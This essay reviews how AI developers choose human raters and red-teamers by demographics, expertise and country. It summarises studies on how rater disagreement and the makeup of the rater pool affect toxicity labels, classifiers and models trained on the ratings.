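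Three of the five balanced samples were demographic in the usual sense. Two of these aimed to represent a country's population, and one balanced men and women. Of the other two samples, one balanced liberals with conservatives and one drew on different debating circuits. For 45 datasets, the creators gave no information about the raters, so nobody can check how varied those pools were. The search for datasets ended in August 2024 and covered one academic field, so companies' preference data may follow a different pattern.

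### A pool for each country

Some recent projects choose raters by country because laws and customs differ. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Google, Microsoft, universities and public agencies built for models that accept both text and images. Its 6,448 prompts concern Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. In one, the user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. The gift is physically harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Other prompts depend on law, such as one about whether to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore.

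Local experts wrote the prompts, and three local raters judged each answer in the human-rated sample. The raters had to be adults, fully bilingual in English and the local language, and experienced in relevant work. They judged separately whether an answer was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate. Country of residence is a demographic trait, but Parrish and colleagues used it to find people who know the local rules. The researchers did not try to match each country's population, and could not have with pools this small.

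The project had 12 Indian raters, four each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, and each group was half women and half men. All eight Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu. When Parrish and colleagues sorted the prompts by the cause of possible offence, religious and mythological insensitivity was more prominent in India than elsewhere. If a Hindi answer gave bad advice about a Muslim custom, three Hindus would have judged it. They might have known the custom well, but balancing the group by gender did not ensure that. For these prompts, the developer would do better to select raters by their knowledge of the relevant religion.

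Recruitment also varied by country. Two outside companies, Welo Data and DesiCrew, supplied most of the paid raters. The local partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh recruited volunteers. Nine of the project's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean answers. Much of the demographic information came from a voluntary survey sent to 107 contributors, 34 of whom replied.

Agreement between raters also varied widely. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, raters in Bangladesh and Singapore scored above 0.9, while those in Taiwan, Pakistan and India scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Korean raters hired by an outside company scored above 0.9 on answers to English prompts, but the co-authors scored only about 0.5 on answers in Korean. Both the language and the raters differed, so either could explain the gap. High agreement could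 mean that the raters had solid local knowledge or that the local team had recruited similar people.

### Experts on red teams

Anthropic recruited its first red teams from the same kind of crowd workers who provided its preference data. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023), the company contrasted that earlier work with a new concern about capabilities that could affect national security. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reports that the company described two kinds of human red team, one with an open-ended, general task and one made up of experts in a particular area, such as national security, high-risk safety problems, or regional risks that involve several languages or subtle cultural differences. The company valued experts because they could investigate one threat in depth.

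Anthropic still uses both, as its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows. It also recruits for adversarial skill, and has advertised for a *Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards* to find weaknesses across its products before malicious people can exploit them. Anthropic also works with testers from two government AI institutes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access to Anthropic's systems helped these testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, so an expert's results depend partly on what the company lets them see.

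OpenAI has given the fullest account of how it recruits outside testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company first decides which risks to test, then looks for suitable people. For GPT-4, its priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, experience with misleading pictures and with bias was more relevant. Scientists helped test whether the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Other testers contributed knowledge of law, medicine or regional politics.

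Ahmad and colleagues list gender, age, education, location and language alongside profession as ways the members of an ideal team may differ, but they do not say how much of the team each group should make up. This is reasonable, since a red team needs only one person to find each fault. Demographic variety can still help where expertise would not. When OpenAI tested the speech features of GPT-4o, the red team's range of voices and accents gave the company material to check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers. A phonetician could have predicted which accents might cause trouble, but the company still needed recordings of people who had them.

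One stated reason for inviting outsiders is their independence, which Ahmad and colleagues expect to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That independence is partial, since OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they know the model best, though outside testers can add to the list. After the tests, the staff also decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and whether to write a new one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about acceptable behaviour, and that bringing the public's views into such decisions needs further work.

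The choice of red-teamers can affect how later models are tested. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those from human red-teamers, and turned the results into automatic tests. Developers can run such tests cheaply and repeatedly on later models. A subject that no red-teamer thought of will probably be missing from these tests too, unless someone adds it from another source.

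Automation has also changed how OpenAI reports its testing. In the safeguards passage of its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for ways around the safeguards, but describes the people involved only as "expert humans and external testers". The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions internal and external testing and difficult requests from human red-teaming, again without describing the testers. Ahmad and colleagues had listed testers' backgrounds and focus areas among the details that a developer might disclose.

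The Astra card also includes results from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. The developer can reuse these criteria, so the physicians don't have to compare every new answer. This approach works best when the physicians can anticipate what a good answer should contain.

Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for their choice of raters, or none. Sarkar and Faik argue that existing transparency rules focus on models, data and procedures and neglect the organizational decisions behind them, including which platform supplies the raters and what they earn. Even when a company publishes its selection criteria, outsiders can't tell without numbers whether it found people who met them, or how many "external experts" it used.

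IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how the Singaporean government agency worked with partner institutes to identify "representative groups of domain experts" in each participating country. The experts tested four models for cultural bias in English and regional languages. Local institutes probably know the local experts better than a company in California. However, a group that represents a country's experts well may not resemble its population.

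### Matching people to the group concerned

Developers can also use demographics to decide who judges which answer. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) treated lived experience as a form of expertise. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of a demographic group rated possible hate speech or stereotypes about that group.

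If a group makes up 6% of a pool that mirrors the population, and two randomly chosen raters judge each conversation, only about 12% of conversations will have at least one rater from that group. Matching raters to conversations about their group gives each of those conversations two raters from the group without changing the group's share of the pool.

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google DeepMind chatbot, trying to make it break safety rules. A computer program generated the instructions for each conversation, including which rule to target. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The researchers assigned half of these attempts to members of the targeted group and half to people outside it.

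Two raters then scored each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their scores in writing. If their scores were two or more points apart, a third matched rater read both explanations and gave a separate verdict, and the researchers kept all three ratings. To measure the effect of matching, they also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the conversations.

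The table below shows the results for the two rules. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if group membership made no difference.

| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who found that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Raters who found that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
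| Testers who made it break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Testers who made it break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Matching made a clear difference only when people rated hate speech. For both rules together, the paper's tables show that members found a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 38% or 39%. Weidinger and colleagues give 30% for outsiders in the text, which would roughly double the gap. The tables are more credible, since an overall rate of 30% doesn't fit with rates of about 41% for each rule.

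A higher rate doesn't prove that the members were more accurate, because the study had no independent correct answer. The two groups' written reasons suggest that they noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. A developer who wants to catch veiled insults has some reason to use matched raters, but may want outsiders too.

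The results give much less support for matching the testers. Members of a group were no better than outsiders at making the chatbot break the assigned rule. Clear instructions told everyone what to aim for, which may have reduced any advantage members had. Weidinger and colleagues also sorted samples of nearly 4,000 conversations from several projects by theme. About 25% of those from STAR concerned gender and racial bias, compared with 4% in an earlier Anthropic project with open-ended instructions. The projects also used different people and models, but a developer can evidently direct a red team towards a subject without replacing its members.

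STAR matched people by race and gender labels, without asking what they knew. Fazelpour and Fleisher would object that belonging to a group doesn't by itself bring the relevant knowledge. STAR didn't test this, because it did not compare group members who had studied prejudice or organized against it with members who had not. Its procedure for disagreements does meet another of their concerns. When two raters disagreed, a third usually weighed both explanations instead of siding with one, so a rater who recognized a coded insult had a chance to explain it.

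### Who can take the work

Developers can apply their stated criteria only to people who are willing and able to do the job. Paying by the task favours people who work quickly. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much more quickly and supplied about 80% of the total. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time so that nobody had a reason to rush. Unpaid projects, such as parts of Pluralis, depend on people who can afford to volunteer. The pool can also skew young. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey were under 35, and only about 4% of STAR's participants gave their age as 55 or over. Older people who take several medicines have a large stake in medical advice, but they would have found few people their age in either pool.

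Language requirements exclude others. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, and every STAR participant lived in the United States. Pluralis covered more languages but required fluent English, which rules out people who speak only Urdu or Tamil. Unlike bilingual users, these people can't ask again in English when the model answers poorly in their own language. Anthropic recruited only US workers on Mechanical Turk after spot checks suggested that data from the site's general and international workers was considerably worse, though Bai and colleagues did not study this systematically.

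Screening that protects raters can also remove some of those with the most at stake. Welo Data asks people to opt in before they see sensitive material, and DesiCrew interviews candidates to assess their resilience and suitability for disturbing content. These precautions are sensible, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalized groups. But someone who has suffered severe online abuse may decline the work or fail the interview. A developer could still ask her what a good answer would have looked like, without making her read hundreds of bad ones.

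Confidentiality especially limits who can join a red team. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers may discover methods that would help criminals, so the company must strictly control access and information. They also worry that testers with research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. Both concerns give a company reason to prefer people it already trusts. A researcher who needs to publish, or a campaigner who wants to warn the public, may refuse confidentiality terms, and the company loses a tester who had good reason to look hard for faults.

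## What predicts disagreement between raters

Leaving older people, or people who speak only Tamil, out of a rater pool changes the data only if they would have judged the answers differently. Researchers test this in two ways. Some give the same texts to separately recruited groups and compare the ratings. Others train a model to predict how a particular person rated a particular text, then check whether adding that person's age, opinions or earlier ratings improves the predictions. Most of this work concerns toxic or offensive language.

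Differences between people are only one source of disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also lists problems with the text, unclear instructions and randomness. It distinguishes disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, time or knowledge from disagreement that remains. Only the second kind reflects a real difference of opinion, but a simple comparison of ratings mixes the two.

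The text can matter much more than who reads it. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three language models with those of individual people in four datasets. The best predictor of whether a model would match a given person was how much people disagreed about the text, far ahead of the person's sex, race or education. This is partly because no single label can match people who contradict one another. Differences by race were also inconsistent, with the models agreeing more often with white raters in two datasets and with non-white raters in a third.

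### Three pools at Google

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a large Google study, compared whole pools of raters. A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Anyone who belonged to both groups went into only one pool. Candidates had to get at least 75% of the screening questions right. The researchers left ambiguous questions about the two groups out of the screening to avoid teaching candidates a "correct" answer on the point under study.

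Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, producing 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers chose the rest without regard to either group. The raters scored toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion, on a four-point scale. They also marked identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

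On average, the pools barely differed. Each odds ratio in the table is the odds that a control rater would apply a label divided by the odds for a rater in the other pool, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Label | Control against LGBTQ | Control against African American |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
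| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Every difference except the 0.986 was statistically significant, but with this many ratings even tiny differences are. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 19.3% toxic. The ratios for threats are further from 1, though the pools' threat ratings differed widely on fewer than 1% of comments.

The pools differed more on individual comments than on average. For about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score was at least one point away from that of the African American pool, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. The gaps went in both directions. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five African American raters, and none of the control raters, objected to a comment pointing out that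 a killer was black and the victims white. These examples come from the hundred widest gaps, so they may not be typical.

Of the comments with wide gaps between the two averages, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 50% of the comments where the averages matched exactly. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend specialized pools of raters for comments that mention identities.

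The 71% is only slightly above the rate for all comments, because the sample was designed so that about two-thirds of comments mentioned one of the two groups. Chance must also account for some of the 12%, and perhaps a good deal of it, because panels of five are small. If half of all people would score a comment "toxic" and half "not toxic", which are two points apart on this scale, two panels of five drawn from the same pool would differ by a full point or more about 11% of the time. If only a fifth of people would call the comment toxic, this would still happen about 4% of the time. The researchers published every rating, so anyone could estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the pool labels and counting the wide gaps again.

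The researchers also trained a separate toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Test set | Control | LGBTQ | African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

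No rater pool produced the best classifier on every test. The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings was better than the control at recognizing harmless uses of "queer" and "homosexual". The one trained on African American ratings was worse than the control at recognizing harmless uses of "gay" and "queer", so whatever its raters knew about their own group did not carry over to another. The test sets' own labels did not come from specialized pools, and Goyal and colleagues point out that a different group of labellers might have changed which classifier scored best.

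Goyal and colleagues' study does not clearly support either side of the wider argument. It did not test quotas, because its pools did not mirror the population, and it did not measure what raters knew or how much abuse they had faced. The researchers used identity as a proxy for stake and expertise. People targeted by toxic comments have more to lose from a bad filter, and the researchers reasoned that their experiences may have taught them to recognize abuse. The researchers chose this proxy partly because activists with relevant expertise are hard to find and expensive to recruit. As a result, the study, like Google DeepMind's STAR, did not separate group members who had studied prejudice from those who had not.

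### Activists, residents and students

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, tested expertise more directly by comparing feminist and antiracist activists with amateurs who were not selected for knowledge of the subject. Zhang and colleagues report that the amateurs were more likely to label tweets as hate speech. Later researchers often describe the amateurs' extra labels as mistakes. They may be right, since someone who knows how a word is used can tell a hostile use from a harmless one, but this description treats the activists' labels as the standard.

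The activists' labels had produced better hate speech models, but they later turned out to have problems. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the activists'. They then ran the classifiers on tweets they call black-aligned, from users whose language resembled African American English, and tweets they call white-aligned, from users whose language resembled that of white Americans.

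| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowd workers, second dataset | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

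The activist-trained classifier flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones, a ratio in the middle of the range. In percentage points, its gap was among the smallest, and it flagged racism equally often in both groups of tweets. Using activists did not remove the bias, but the comparison can't show whether they caused it, because the datasets also contain different tweets. Many of the sexist tweets in the collection that the activists partly relabelled came from arguments about one Australian television show, and a classifier that counts words will learn the vocabulary of those arguments. To isolate the effect of the labellers, researchers would have to train two classifiers on the same tweets, one with each group's labels, and run both on the black-aligned and white-aligned sets.

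Academic training and local knowledge can also conflict. Díaz and colleagues cite a Chicago project in which residents and trained social-work students interpreted Twitter images differently. The researchers, Patton and colleagues (2019), treated the residents as the domain experts. A developer who asked only for age, sex and ethnicity could not have told a long-time resident from a newcomer who gave the same answers.

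### Attitudes and experience

If people's opinions predict their ratings as accurately as their demographics do, a developer could ask about opinions instead. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tested this on a large set of online comments, each rated by five Americans from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The raters had also answered demographic questions and a short survey about their online lives, including which kinds of site they used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic content, and whether they thought such content was a problem. The table shows the average gap between the rating a model predicted and the rating the person gave.

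| What the model knew | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The text only | 0.88 |
| The text and the rater's demographics | 0.79 |
| The text and the rater's survey answers | 0.79 |
| The text, the rater's race, whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, and which social media they used | 0.79 |
| The text and all the demographic and survey answers | 0.69 |

Three answers did as well as the full demographic profile. That profile included political stance and the importance of religion, which many people would call attitudes rather than demographics. Census traits alone might therefore have done worse than opinions.

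Among single questions, the rater's opinion on toxic posts gave the lowest error (0.87), just ahead of race (0.88). Models given only the rater's sex or only their social media use had an error of 1.0, which is worse than having no information about the rater. Social media use was still useful when combined with race and the opinion on toxic posts. This makes the ranking of single questions unreliable, though the result for the three together is more reliable.

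Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot recruit a perfectly representative pool should give priority to the traits that most affect ratings, such as race. This makes sense if the aim is to estimate the population's average rating. But a trait can predict someone's ratings without making those ratings any better. Someone who thinks toxic posts are a serious problem will presumably mark more posts as toxic, so a developer could make a filter stricter by hiring more people with that opinion, whether or not the stricter labels were justified. A pharmacist's licence and a belief in homeopathy may both predict how someone rates advice about a missed dose, but only the licence is a reason to trust the rating.

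### Knowing the person or knowing the group

A language model that seems to learn about groups may be learning about individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The researchers trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, sex, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

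When the model already had other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no substantial gain. For people whose ratings the model didn't have, neither made much difference.

Most of the small gain from demographics came from raters whose combination of traits nobody else in the test shared. If the data contain only one Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can use it to learn her personal habits. There was no consistent gain for profiles that many raters shared.

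This raises a doubt about the best result in the Fleisig study. Fewer than 9% of the full sets of answers belonged to more than one person, so the model given all the answers could often have identified individual raters. This is much less of a problem for the version given three answers, because an average of about 31 people shared each combination. Its improvement over the text alone, from 0.88 to 0.79, is the better evidence that knowing something about a rater helps.

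The test on unseen people is the closest to the problem of recruiting raters, because a developer deciding whom to hire has the candidates' application forms but none of their ratings. The results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the developer will learn very little about how a candidate will rate from four demographic questions on the form; the developer would learn more from a short trial task.

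*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, using only people's earlier ratings and no demographics. Predictions were worse for raters who tended to disagree with everyone else, and the number of ratings a person had supplied made no reliable difference. A developer therefore could not safely replace its dissenting raters with a program that imitates them.

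### Group effects in averages

Demographics look more useful for predicting many people's ratings at once. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets in which several people had rated each text. In one of them, DICES (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023), raters judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. Each DICES conversation in this study had about 81 ratings on average.

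Demographic groups in DICES differed only slightly on safety. No single trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation between people judging the same conversation, and the most that any trait explained in the three datasets was 6.2%. Two raters from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two raters from different groups, when overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. By the variance formula given earlier, stratifying by a trait that explains 6.2% of the variation is equivalent to adding about seven raters per hundred, and stratifying by one that explains 1.7% is equivalent to adding fewer than two.

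Wang and colleagues then asked language models to predict the ratings with and without the raters' demographic profiles. The profiles barely helped the models predict individuals' ratings, and accuracy stayed just under 59% for models without extra training. For the average of all the raters' verdicts, the models' squared error fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128, when they also reasoned about how each profile might affect the judgment. This is because averaging many people's ratings cancels out personal quirks but keeps shared tendencies, so the same small amount of information in the profiles is easier to see in the average.

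Some of the improvement had little to do with knowledge of particular groups. Without profiles, the models predicted far too often that almost no one would find a text offensive. For 37% of the texts, they predicted that fewer than 10% of raters would object, but this was true of only 17% of the texts. Adding a profile lowered the 37% to about 26%. Simply mentioning a specific person seems to have led the models to predict more disagreement.

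Predictions can also improve on average while getting worse for some groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 models on three of the five tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues had used. With no profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group moved its ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A developer who lacks Black raters therefore can't replace them with a model told to answer as a Black person.

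A small average effect can also hide a large disagreement about a few texts. For example, two equally large groups might rate 1,000 conversations, with half of all raters calling each one unsafe. On 950 of them, the groups are equally likely to say "unsafe". On the other 50, 80% of one group and 20% of the other say it. Group membership then explains 36% of the variation on those 50 conversations but only 1.8% overall, about the same as the highest figure for DICES. If the 50 all concern something that one group knows well, such as a religious custom or a type of harassment, a developer who looked only at the overall figure would drop the raters needed to judge them. The DICES figure doesn't show whether its differences are concentrated in a few conversations. To find out, researchers would have to report the differences for each conversation, with enough raters from each group to rule out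 chance.

Even the average for a single text can hide a difference between groups. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies. The two groups had the same average, but the men's ratings were all near the middle of the scale, while two women found the comment completely inoffensive and one found it very offensive. Eight people are too few to show anything about men and women in general, but comparing only the averages would have missed this difference.

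### Disagreement inside a community

If members of a group mostly agreed about language aimed at them, a few raters could speak for the rest. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* using reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some of the people they target have adopted as terms of solidarity or pride. The researchers recruited 21 people through networks for Black, LGBTQ and female AI researchers. Each person rated 100 posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to, and six to nine people rated each set of posts.

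Agreement was low on every question. The highest Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.33, for whether a post containing a slur against women was derogatory. When the researchers asked whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20. For the slur against Black people, supposing the author was an outsider, it was −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

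These raters shared professional circles as well as an identity. The researchers didn't train them, expecting them to understand how AI systems use labels. The raters still disagreed. In interviews with seven of them, the researchers found that upbringing and personal history with a word affected how people read it.

More information would probably have reduced some of the disagreement. The raters saw only the text of each post, without the author's profile or the replies. One person took a mention of lemonade as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought the same post meant nothing. One of the slurs is also British slang for a cigarette. Chance and colleagues regard disagreement as essential to how communities understand reclaimed words. Their interviews support this, but their design cannot separate such disagreement from confusion about what a post meant. They also had no outsiders rate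 the posts, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have agreed with one another even less, or more because they all missed the same thing.

The study is still evidence against letting one or two people represent a group. Google DeepMind's red-teaming project assigned two members of the targeted group to each conversation about hate speech. If agreement within groups is as low as it was in this study, another two members could easily judge the same conversation differently. Larger panels would give a steadier estimate of the group's opinion, but would not show which members were right.

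None of these studies measured group membership, stake and expertise in the same people. Fleisig and colleagues came closest by asking raters about their experience of toxic content, but they did not test whether anyone could recognize a coded insult. Researchers could separate the three by recruiting members of a targeted group who have worked as moderators or campaigned against abuse, members who have done neither, and outsiders with and without that experience. They would ask how much abuse each person had faced, and have everyone rate the same posts and explain their ratings. If the experienced outsiders' ratings were closer to the experienced members' ratings than the inexperienced members' ratings were, selecting raters by group alone would be a mistake. People who did not know who had written the explanations could then judge which were sound.

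## Whether a different rater pool produces a different model

Even if two groups of people rate text differently, models trained on their ratings may behave alike. Training blends individual raters' choices, and the model's earlier training also shapes what it writes, so a modest difference between the groups could disappear. Google's three rater pools did yield toxicity classifiers with different strengths, but a classifier only labels text rather than writing it. To see how raters affect a chatbot, researchers have to train copies of the same model on different people's feedback and compare what the copies write.

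### Seven models and three pairs of rater groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran this experiment with 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. A small language model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

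The groups rated the answers differently. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women, so if half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals.

The researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used direct preference optimization to train one copy of a model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the new answers from 0 to 1 and marked each one as emotionally aware or not. The table gives the average differences across the seven models, with toxicity converted to a 100-point scale.

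| Raters compared | Quality | Difference between the trained models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −3.5 points | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +4.9 points | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +4.6 points | 0.001 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures (3.4, 5.0 and 4.7). By either set of figures, the choice of raters had a small effect on the finished models. Training on one quality did not significantly change the difference on the other.

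The emotional awareness results are hard to interpret. Black and conservative participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that generous raters give high marks to good and bad answers alike, so their ratings do little to teach a model the difference. Another is that the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are closer to White and liberal participants' views of emotional awareness. In that case, a model that gave Black users what they considered an aware answer would still lose points. Two human experts checked 50 of the judge's scores and agreed with 85% of them, but this doesn't establish whose view of awareness the scores reflect. Having members of each group rate both models' answers would settle that question.

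The p-values are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they reflect how consistently the difference appeared across seven models that all learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied 690 ratings per quality. Another 138 people could have produced a different result, especially since members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the six groups. One check would be to split the women into two random halves, train a model on each half, and measure the gap. If such gaps were often around 3 points, gender would not be needed to explain the 3.5-point difference.

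Even if the gender effect is real, a quota would produce only a fraction of it. The experiment compared an all-female pool with an all-male one, whereas a quota might reduce the share of men from 60% to 50%. If the effect is proportional to the change in that share, toxicity would fall by about 0.35 points.

### How the developer combines the ratings

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they processed the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

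| What the researchers did with the ratings | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating, on a five-point scale | 24.2 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to three points | 22.5 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to two points | 19.8 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Took the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Took one rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

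Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, a gap of 8.4 points. That is more than twice the difference between the models trained on women's ratings and men's ratings. The choice of algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, compared with 2.0 for GRPO.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The averaging result partly supports this, but it also shows that the training data doesn't need to record who disagreed. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, which ignores the third person's objection. The average rounds to 2, so the objection still affects the rating.

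Majority voting barely beat using one person's rating, probably because each answer had only about three raters choosing among five ratings. All three could easily choose differently, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority voting might do much better with 30 raters per answer.

The methods also left different amounts of data. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, while majority voting left one rating per answer. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity left about 260. The two-point scale discarded neutral ratings. The fairest comparison is between averaging and majority voting, because both give one rating per answer. Averaging was still ahead by 7.1 points.

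Some of the benefit of averaging several people's ratings may come from reducing an error introduced by the study's design. Direct preference optimization needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, but participants rated answers one at a time. Since each person saw five answers drawn at random from 1,761, most training pairs probably compared one person's rating with another's. If one rater was strict and the other lenient, the pair could record a preference that neither of them held.

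The study doesn't test selection by expertise, although the researchers argue that safe AI needs both expert knowledge and democratic representation. They grouped people by gender, politics and ethnicity, so a counsellor who works with victims of harassment counted the same as anyone else in her demographic group. Every prompt was about gender, so the demographic effects could be smaller on subjects such as tax or medicine.

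### Who picks the best model

A cheaper test uses finished models and changes who chooses between them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using conversations that participants had with 21 chatbots in late 2023. Their appendix describes the ideal experiment, which would train models on feedback from, say, 100 American men and measure how well those models served American women. That was beyond the paper's scope, so they simulated the simpler choice between finished models.

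The researchers began with participants matched to the American population by age, ethnicity and gender. They repeatedly drew small groups from this sample, found the chatbot each group rated highest, and imposed it on everyone. Four kinds of group were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. The other three contained 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers then measured how well the winning chatbot served the whole sample, non-male participants, non-White participants and those under 45. For each population, they measured the average rating its members gave the chatbot and how often they picked it when its answer was among those shown.

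Smaller groups were more likely to choose a chatbot that people in general liked less. Make-up also mattered, as a representative group of 100 did better for the population than a group of 100 men. For any minimum average rating, the representative group was at least as likely to choose a chatbot that met it.

All-White groups appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the overall average would have seen no reason to recruit non-White raters. This supports demographic balance as a matter of fairness to minorities, but not as a way to raise the average. The simulation also shows a limit on what any pool can achieve. Even the most popular chatbot won only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, so most people preferred a different one whichever group chose.

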